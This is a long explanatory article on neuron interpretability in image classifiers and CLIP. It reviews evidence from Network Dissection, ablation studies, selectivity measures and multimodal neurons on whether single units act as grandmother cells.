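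For each neuron (here a filter with a map of activations), they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged its map for each image to the size of the labels and marked the region above that threshold. The neuron's score for a concept is its overlap with the concept's labelled region, or "intersection over union":

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|,

where M is the neuron's region, L the labelled region, and the sums run over the images that have a label of the same type, such as an object label. A score of 1 means that the two regions always match exactly. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and named it after the concept with that score.

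Freiesleben objects that the 0.04 cutoff is surprisingly low, that Bau and colleagues never explained it, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues had already written that a different cutoff changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them. That is enough to compare networks, but not to show that a particular neuron stands for a particular concept.

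A score of 0.04 is also hard to interpret, because very different neurons can get it. If a neuron marks 500 positions, all on lamps, and lamps cover 12,500 positions, it scores 500/12,500, or 0.04, with 100% precision and 4% recall. If another neuron also marks 500 positions but only 39 are on lamps, and lamps cover 500 positions, it scores about 0.04 too, with precision and recall both about 8%. The first neuron is a reliable sign of a lamp, while the second is almost useless. Because the threshold lets each neuron mark only 0.5% of positions, no neuron can score well on a concept that covers much of the images.

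A neuron with a low overlap score, which means it marks an object's location poorly, can still be good at detecting whether the object is present. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to a VGG-16 network trained on scenes and found an airplane neuron with an overlap of only 0.09. When they tested it on ImageNet photographs, its highest activation in each picture separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of its success rates on the two groups).

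### Which networks had the most detectors

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, breaks down the neurons of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by layer. For the version of AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, the table shows how many neurons had a written description of the images that activated them most that people accepted as accurate.

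| Convolutional layer | Neurons | With an accepted description | Colours and textures | Objects | Parts, materials and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 | 109 | 30 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 | 127 | 40 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 | 114 | 45 |

Later layers had more neurons for objects and fewer for colours and textures. For the neurons counted in the last layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the written descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

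The overlap score gives lower counts. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer passed as object detectors, and they covered only 40 different objects, according to slides from MIT CSAIL. Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks and found that ResNet's detected the most distinct concepts, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on objects. Even in ResNet, as Freiesleben notes, only a small fraction of the neurons passed, and up to 37 of them detected airplanes.

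How a network was trained mattered as much as its design. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Le and colleagues found a face neuron without using labels, but labels seem to help a lot in producing object neurons.

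### Rotating the neurons

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as single neurons. If that were generally true, calling a neuron a "lamp neuron" would mean little, since almost any direction in the layer would be as easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating the layer's axes.

"Network Dissection" (2017) multiplied the 256 activations at each position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new value is a weighted mixture of all the old ones. With just two neurons, a lamp might give the activations (10, 0) and a car (0, 10). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (7.1, 7.1) and (−7.1, 7.1), so the second value no longer distinguishes the lamp from the car. The rotation loses no information, because it keeps the points equally far apart and can be reversed.

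After a full random rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the network could use both about equally well.

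This is good evidence that the neurons in these networks line up with nameable concepts far more often than they would by chance. It also helps explain the earlier result, since judging by top images alone could make random directions look as meaningful as neurons. Some of the random mixtures, such as one for heads, looked perfectly consistent in their top images, and only their overlap scores over the whole dataset showed that they were worse than the best single neuron.

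However, the test compares neurons only with random directions. A network might represent lamps best with a particular combination of five neurons, which a random rotation would almost never produce. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a concept that a group of neurons represents jointly. It also misses concepts that are not in the dataset, such as the corner of a room.

Network Dissection also leaves out all activations below a neuron's top 0.5%. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold, they found that a neuron for paintings and a neuron for horses were both sensitive to the colour brown. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise proposes that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. A name based on a neuron's strongest responses may describe little of what it does the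 rest of the time.

Overlap between a neuron's responses and a concept also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. Freiesleben argues that a neuron represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and the network loses the ability to recognise the concept without it. The 2017 studies tested only the first condition, and ablations soon made the second harder to judge. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing class-selective neurons reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others.

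## Did those vision neurons respond to one object and nothing else?

Most did not. When researchers scored neurons on whole datasets, and not just on the images that activated them most, most of the supposed object neurons missed many instances of their object, responded to many other things, or both.

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) tested whether convolutional networks contain grandmother cells by looking for filters with both high precision and high recall for a class of object.

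### Scoring 256 filters on 20 kinds of object

Agrawal and colleagues took a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded the highest activation of each of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. Their test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object and assigned it to one of 20 classes. For every filter and class, they ranked the boxed objects by activation and calculated the average precision:

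AP = (1/N) Σᵢ P(rᵢ),

where N is the number of objects in the class, rᵢ is the rank of the i-th of them, and P(r) is the precision among the top r objects. Suppose there are three cats and a filter ranks them first, second and tenth. The precision is 100% at the first two cats and 30% at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.77.

Agrawal and colleagues found grandmother-like filters for only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat. Person is the easiest of these because people are by far the most common objects in the dataset, so even a filter that responded at random would often respond to one. For most classes, even the five best filters lost a lot of precision at modest recall.

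They then measured how many filters it takes to recognise each class. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted activations, on all 256 filters and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. Then they trained new classifiers on the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table shows how many filters they needed to reach 50% and 90% of the performance with all 256. They tested the network after training on ImageNet and again after further training on PASCAL.

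| Class | Half, ImageNet only | Half, after PASCAL | 90%, ImageNet only | 90%, after PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues found that classifiers typically needed 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance, and at least 80 for birds, boats, tables and sofas. One filter was enough to reach half of full performance on people and, after the extra training, on bicycles, but the bicycle classifier still needed 30 filters to reach 90%. So the best candidates for grandmother cells carried a good part of the information about their class, but far from all of it.

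They also listed the 50 most useful filters for each class, found little overlap between the lists, and took this as further evidence that the code is distributed. It could equally indicate a sparse code in which each class has its own group of filters. The groups can't be completely separate, though, because the average filter appears on about four of the 20 lists.

Another of their experiments suggests that a neuron's strongest activations are only a small part of what it contributes. They replaced every activation above zero with 1, left the rest at 0, and trained classifiers on the result. In the first fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, the average score over the 20 classes fell only from 71.7% to 71.5%. In the last convolutional layer, it fell from 65.6% to 60.8%. In the fully connected layer, then, the classifiers did almost as well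 without information about how strongly each active neuron responded.

### Are single neurons special at all?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the source of the claim that Bau and colleagues later tested by rotating a layer's axes. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most activated each neuron, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, and did the same for random directions in the same layer.

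In the digit network, the top images for one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a round stroke at the bottom. Those for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Both sets looked coherent, and so did the sets from AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning is in the layer's space as a whole, not in the individual neurons.

Random directions might look this good because similar images tend to produce similar activations, so they lie close together in the layer's space. The images furthest along any direction are then likely to be close to each other and look alike. If this is right, coherent top images are weak evidence that a random direction or a single neuron is selective. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis covers only a particular subset of images and doesn't explain what happens with the rest.

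The rotation test did use the whole dataset, so it is stronger evidence on whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about GoogLeNet, reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This is consistent with both results.

Szegedy and colleagues were still right that a network can work well without neurons that line up with concepts. Zhou and colleagues retrained their scene-recognising AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training. The number of concept detectors fell significantly, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training.

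### A monarch butterfly neuron

A neuron can be much more selective than a random direction and still be a poor detector. Gale and colleagues therefore tested how well the most selective neurons in AlexNet pick out a class of object. One of them, Jeffrey Bowers, has defended the idea of grandmother cells in the brain, so he had reason to welcome a positive result.

They compared several measures that researchers had used to identify object neurons. The strictest was localist selectivity, which requires every image of a class to activate the neuron more than any other image does. Three others can be written as formulas:

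Top-60 precision = n/60

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Informedness = H − F

In the first, n is how many of the 60 images that activate the neuron most are from its best class. CCMAS, or class-conditional mean activation selectivity, compares the neuron's average activation for its best class, μ_A, with its average for all other images, μ_B, and reaches 1 if the neuron doesn't activate for any other image. In the third, H is the neuron's recall, the share of the class's images that activate it above some threshold, and F is the share of all other images that do. Researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest value.

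One of the neurons, fc6.1199, is in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which gives a top-60 precision of 0.98.

But Gale and colleagues tested 721,536 images, of which 1,241 showed monarch butterflies. The 59 monarch images in the top 60 are less than 5% of those. The neuron's activation was exactly zero for 72 others, so its recall can't exceed about 94% unless zero counts as a response.

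Lowering the threshold to include more butterflies also lets in other images, which outnumber butterflies by about 580 to 1. If 1% of the other images pass the threshold, there are 7,203 false alarms, almost six times the number of butterflies in the whole dataset. The neuron's informedness was 0.82 at its best threshold. The table shows what precision would be for several combinations of H and F that give this value.

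| Butterflies above threshold (H) | Other images above threshold (F) | Butterflies | Other images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1% | 1,030 | 7,203 | 12.5% |
| 85% | 3% | 1,055 | 21,609 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 8% | 1,117 | 57,624 | 1.9% |
| 94% | 12% | 1,167 | 86,435 | 1.3% |

In Gale and colleagues' data, most of the images above the threshold were not butterflies. Butterflies would have been the majority only if fewer than about 0.14% of the other images had passed it.

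The neuron is still informative. In the first row of the table, the chance that an image shows a monarch butterfly rises from 1 in 581 to 1 in 8 when the neuron is active. A later layer could combine this with evidence from other neurons to identify the butterfly reliably.

CCMAS can be just as misleading. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 40 for every butterfly, 40 for 5% of all other images, and zero for the rest. Its average activation is 40 for butterflies and 2 for other images, so its CCMAS is 38/42, or 0.90. But in Gale and colleagues' dataset, about 36,000 other images would activate this neuron as strongly as the 1,241 butterflies do, so its precision would be about 3%.

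Gale and colleagues found that even the most selective hidden neurons in AlexNet had poor recall, low precision, or both. None were nearly as selective as the grandmother-cell units that researchers had reported in some recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. They got similar results for neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier studies had described as object detectors, including some for buses. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

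### Which measure should count?

Informedness also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on how rare the class is. If half the images showed butterflies and H and F stayed the same, informedness wouldn't change, but precision would be about 88% or more in every row of the table. Whether a neuron counts as a good detector therefore depends partly on the collection of images. This also makes a grandmother neuron hard to find in a large dataset, where any one person or thing appears in a tiny share of the images.

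*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. It gives the example of an imaginary neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. The description "animal" has perfect precision, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The description "dog" has perfect recall, because both dogs activate it. Of the three descriptions, only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall.

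They then tested the measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or adding extra ones. A good measure should give the concept a clearly lower score after either change. The five measures that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score from Network Dissection, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Average precision, which Agrawal and colleagues used in 2014, estimates that area.

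Precision among the top images failed, and so did the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept. The difference failed because, if you delete the labels of half the butterflies at random, the average for the other half stays about the same. CCMAS uses the same two averages, so it would have the same problem, as would informedness when the class is rare.

Researchers still disagree about which neurons are selective. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four common measures of face selectivity to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they treated each position of a filter as a separate unit, an index based on responding about twice as strongly to faces as to other things picked out up to 20% of units, while the other three measures picked out 3% at most. When they combined the positions into whole filters,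 a different measure picked out the most, up to 35%. The percentage of "face neurons" in a network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### What people saw in the optimised images

Class labels might be the wrong standard if a neuron responds to something people can recognise but the dataset doesn't label. Gale and colleagues therefore also asked participants whether they could see an object in panels of images optimised to activate neurons in AlexNet. The study used 3,299 panels.

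Participants usually recognised something in the panels for output neurons, but much less often in those for hidden neurons. The output neurons serve as a control because the network's designers assigned each one to a class. People could recognise objects in those panels, so the method can reveal an object when a neuron stands for one. The result is stronger evidence that hidden neurons don't stand for objects than that they have no consistent meaning, because a neuron for a texture or a curve would also produce images without a recognisable object.

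### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for the different kinds of image that activate the same neuron. They took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most and grouped them by similarity. They then averaged 15 images from each group and started an optimisation from each average. An optimisation that starts from a blurred turtle is more likely to produce a turtle, so the method can find responses that a single random start would miss.

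Neurons in convolutional layers often responded to a single object, but many hidden neurons in the fully connected layers seemed to respond to a mixture of very different things. An image optimised to activate one of them looked like a scuba diver combined with a turtle, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron might respond to "something underwater". They also considered that their groups might not be pure enough, or that the neuron might be a true mixture because the network uses it to classify many kinds of image. They tried two other ways of finding which parts of the images mattered, but neither settled the question.

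Neuron 4e:55 in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is a clearer case. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* reported that it responded to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out a subtle similarity between cats and cars because the optimised images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron is polysemantic. In a test for cats, its responses to cars would count as false alarms, and vice versa.

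In the same network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of a region and windows at the top. The next layer has no car neuron, and the information about cars is spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

### Could the neurons be clean detectors of something else?

Gale and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for their result. A neuron may respond consistently to an unlabelled feature that is only weakly related to any class, and its responses would then look like a mixture of hits and false alarms.

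Some neurons must have low precision for a single class because they respond to a broader category. ImageNet labels about a hundred breeds of dog separately, so a neuron that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would have a precision of about 1% for any one breed. Some of the butterfly neuron's false alarms may have a similar explanation, because ImageNet has five other classes of butterfly. But those classes have at most 1,300 photographs each, so they can't explain most of the false alarms if several per cent of all images pass the threshold.

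Olah and colleagues give the best evidence of clean neurons that don't correspond to an object class. In an early layer of InceptionV1, they found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These neurons would look useless in a test based on object classes, since curves occur in pictures of almost everything. But when Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves, the neurons responded at the expected angles, and they did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When an image that activated one neuron was slowly rotated, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle responded instead.

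They also examined the weights. A curve neuron gets its input mainly from simpler curve and line neurons arranged along the same curve, and later neurons for circles and spirals use its output. When they set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following this account, it responded much like the original neurons. They say that this does not rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the neurons. The evidence from the weights is still far stronger than a set of the images that activate a neuron most.

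A neuron that responds to a single feature, such as a texture, can also be mistaken for one that responds to an object. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. More varied optimised images suggested that it responded mostly to the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon of a similar colour and texture. The response to the spoon is easier to explain if the neuron detects fur texture than if it detects dogs.

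Someone looking for an unlabelled feature can find one for almost any neuron if they have enough freedom to choose the description. "Something underwater" fits turtles, divers, whales and sharks, but Nguyen and colleagues thought of it after seeing the images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a description on images other than the ones that suggested it. For the underwater neuron, this would mean checking how many new underwater scenes activate it and how many images of other things do.

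Even if the description passed, the neuron would be monosemantic but not a grandmother cell, because it would respond to a kind of scene rather than one specific thing. The same is true of the curve neurons. Neuron 4e:55, whose optimised images show parts of cats and parts of cars, doesn't seem to fit any single description of this kind.

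## Did vision networks depend on their most selective neurons?

Removing almost any one selective neuron from an image classifier had little effect on its overall accuracy across a large set of photographs, but it often made the classifier much worse at recognising a few kinds of scene or object. Removing twenty well-chosen neurons could leave it barely able to recognise a particular kind.

### Why selectivity does not show use

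Suppose neuron A has an activation of 10 for every cat and 0 for everything else, so it passes every test of selectivity. If its outgoing weights are all 0.01, it adds only 0.1 to the total of any neuron in the next layer, and removing it would hardly change the network's answers. Neuron B might respond to cats, cars and shoes and have large outgoing weights, so that removing it would make the network worse at recognizing all three. A researcher who looked only at activations would pick A as the important one.

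*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes 36 neurons that track speckle, a grainy kind of noise, in a network that reconstructs images. Restoring those neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a neuron. Researchers measure a trained network's accuracy on new images, then measure it again on the same images with one neuron's activation fixed at the same value for every image. The drop in accuracy measures how much the network relied on that neuron. In a convolutional network, they fix a filter's entire activation map.

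The usual replacement value is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary for the network. If a neuron's activation is normally between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using whichever constant harms the network least, and attributes any additional damage from other constants to the replacement value itself.

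Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is. If the next layer recognises a cat whenever the activations of neurons A and C add up to more than 8, and each is 10 for cats, removing either neuron changes nothing, but removing both stops the layer from recognising cats. Researchers can't try every combination, since a layer of 512 neurons has about 2.8 billion sets of four. They have to choose an order, for example at random, from the most selective neuron down, or by removing whichever remaining neuron does the most damage. In language models, other components can also partly compensate for a removal by changing what they do, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses as "self-repair".

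### Overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated neurons in three networks: a small fully connected network trained to read handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set activations to zero after finding that fixing them at their average did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. They measured class selectivity with CCMAS, the comparison of average activations that Gale and colleagues later found misleading.

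They then compared each neuron's selectivity with the increase in the network's error after its removal. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the most selective neurons always mattered most. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network, where many highly selective neurons had almost no effect on error. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others.

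Morcos and colleagues also connected reliance on individual neurons with memorisation. They trained some networks on images whose labels they had shuffled at random. Such a network can't learn what cats look like, so it has to memorise the label of each picture. As the researchers removed more neurons in random order, these networks lost accuracy on their training images sooner than networks trained on true labels. They suggest this is because memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so any given neuron is more likely to be in use.

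The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

These removals were in random order, so they show that good networks spread their computation over many neurons, but not that selective neurons are useless. The evidence on selective neurons comes from a separate comparison of each neuron's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it. Morcos and colleagues concluded from this comparison that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

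### Accuracy class by class

A network with hundreds of classes can lose most of its ability to recognize one of them while its average accuracy barely changes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a reply to Morcos and colleagues also from 2018, therefore measured the damage to each class separately. Zhou and his co-authors used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene.

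One AlexNet neuron responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall scene accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses come to 0.1 points, about half of the overall drop. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, which reduces the overall average by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

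The study also confirmed the earlier result, since removing a more selective neuron did less damage to overall accuracy, though it did more damage to the class that neuron affected most. This can happen if a selective neuron helps a few classes a lot while a less selective one helps many classes a little.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because with only 200 test photographs per class, some class will always do badly by chance. Two checks suggest that chance is not the main explanation for the damage. Removing random directions in the same layer did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing neurons did. A simple classifier, given how well a neuron matched various named concepts, also predicted the neuron's worst-hit class 39% of the time in networks it had not been fitted to, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

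Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective neurons hurts the matching classes more than others, but deny that this makes the neurons object detectors. Removing a neuron like the monarch butterfly one could hurt the monarch class even though the neuron also responds to images of other things. Ablation can therefore show that a class depends on a neuron without showing that the neuron responds only to that class.

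The class-by-class result may not carry over to newer designs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the activation patterns most correlated with a class hurt performance on other classes more than on that class. The test used only ten images per class.

### Training networks to be less selective

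An ablated network has already learned to work with the neuron that researchers remove, so the damage doesn't show whether it needed to learn a selective neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what training rewards. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity),

where a negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α encourages them. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

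| Setting | Average selectivity (0 to 1) | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| α = −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |
| α = 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lose only two points of accuracy.

The penalty might only shift class selectivity from single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for its most selective directions. These had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. So in the layers nearest the output, the networks may still have represented classes along directions that no single neuron matched.

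The penalty also applies only to selectivity for whole classes. A wheel neuron that helps recognize trucks, buses and bicycles has low class selectivity, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a network could work without neurons for objects and their parts.

Later work found that class selectivity does matter early in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed 50-layer ResNets as they learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell back in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity in those layers from the start lowered the final accuracy, but starting the penalty after the first pass had almost no effect. The researchers think selective neurons in these layers are mostly left over from a crude early solution.

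They also removed neurons from the trained networks, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did less damage than removing neurons in random order. In the last group of layers it did more damage, although Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it. The difference may come from removing many neurons together, since this can remove neurons that would have compensated for each other's loss.

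### Removing small sets of neurons

Bau and colleagues removed small sets of neurons from the scene-trained VGG-16 network that contains the airplane neuron. For each kind of scene, they first removed the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal hurt performance on training images. They then removed sets of neurons and tested the network on new images. For single classes, the network had to tell that scene from all others, a test on which guessing scores 50%.

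| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming the scene, all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) reports that removing the snow neuron alone lowered accuracy by 9–10%. For the other scenes, removing each one's 20 most important neurons also lowered accuracy on that scene, to 53.0% on average.

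The experiment shows that the network recognised each scene mainly with a few neurons, and that for ski resorts those neurons had sensible names. It doesn't show that the most selective neurons matter most, because Bau and colleagues chose these neurons by how much damage removing them did. The sets also overlap heavily, since choosing 20 of the 512 neurons for each of 365 scenes puts the average neuron in about 14 sets. Neurons that were important to more scenes matched named concepts more closely, as one would expect if snow or trees help to identify many places.

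The same researchers also edited the output of an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into a realistic picture. A "tree neuron" in a generator helps draw trees rather than detect them, because it is active before the picture exists. The researchers switched off the 20 neurons that best matched trees in one layer of a generator trained on photographs of churches. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Other objects stayed the same, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

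Switching on 20 door neurons at a chosen spot added a door whose size and style suited the building. This almost never worked in the sky or on a tree, so other neurons must also influence whether a door appears.

### Was any single neuron indispensable?

None of these experiments found a grandmother-cell neuron. The largest effect of a single neuron was the waterfall neuron's 50 points, but removing it also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs, so it was not dedicated to waterfalls. In the same layer, removing the five neurons that mattered most for a scene lowered its score by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by just over 40. Even without its 20 best tree neurons, the church generator still drew almost half as much tree as before. Another generator, trained on kitchens, had a window neuron whose activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would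 contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows while that neuron was inactive.

Vision networks depend more on larger groups of selective neurons. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, took an AlexNet trained without labels and, in every layer, switched off all the neurons that responded more to faces than to other things. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. In the ten ImageNet classes where accuracy fell most, it dropped by an average of 53.2 points. Switching off the scene-selective neurons slightly improved accuracy on the same ten classes, and switching off random groups of the same size did no such targeted damage. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the affected classes included several dog breeds and "seat belt",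 so the neurons were useful for more than human faces.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) got a cleaner result by suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part of a model that handles images, sound and text. The model almost completely stopped identifying faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. The researchers trained this model so that units with similar responses lie close together on an artificial sheet, which may have made its face units more specialised than those of an ordinary network.

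## Are the person neurons in CLIP grandmother cells?

The person neurons in CLIP are not grandmother cells, although they come closer than the neurons in ordinary image classifiers. CLIP, an image-recognition system that OpenAI introduced in 2021, has neurons that each respond to a particular famous person in photographs, drawings and writing. But they also respond to things associated with that person, and most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own.

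### Why captions favour neurons for people

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. If v is the list for an image and u the list for a text, their similarity is

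sim = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other pictures' captions. To sort new photographs, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the most similar one.

Telling one politician from another doesn't help a classifier predict ImageNet labels, but it does help CLIP match photographs to captions. If ten photographs show men speaking at microphones, the men's names may be all that distinguishes the captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues make a similar point in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) about photographs taken in stadiums, which are hard to caption without recognising the sport and sometimes the player. Famous names were also common in CLIP's training data, because Radford and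 colleagues gathered pictures partly by searching for the titles of popular Wikipedia articles.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues mainly studied a convolutional version of CLIP, a ResNet-50 scaled up about four times, and looked at the last convolutional layer of its image network. One neuron there responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". They compared it with the Halle Berry cell, which responded to a similar range of images, and contrasted it with a neuron from InceptionV1 that responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

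The Spider-Man neuron meets the "however presented" part of the grandmother-cell definition much better than earlier vision neurons do. It doesn't meet the "and nothing else" part, because it also responds to photographs of real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man comics. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her.

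To estimate how many of the layer's neurons people can interpret, the researchers checked a sample of 50 by hand. They judged 38 of them interpretable, or 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, and the researchers couldn't yet interpret the remaining three (6%).

The interval accounts for the small sample but not for the weakness of the test. The researchers judged each neuron by images optimised to activate it and by the pictures and written words that activated it most. Top images can hide low precision, as they did for the monarch butterfly neuron in AlexNet. "Interpretable" also covers neurons for things other than people, such as seasons, art styles and words ending in "-ing".

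*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) used an automatic method to describe 512 neurons in the last layer of a smaller convolutional CLIP. An older method had labelled 168 of them just "text". The new method often found the specific written word that activated a neuron, or the text's subject, such as video games. A neuron that responds only to one written word would be selective, but it would respond to a narrower range of images than the Spider-Man neuron does.

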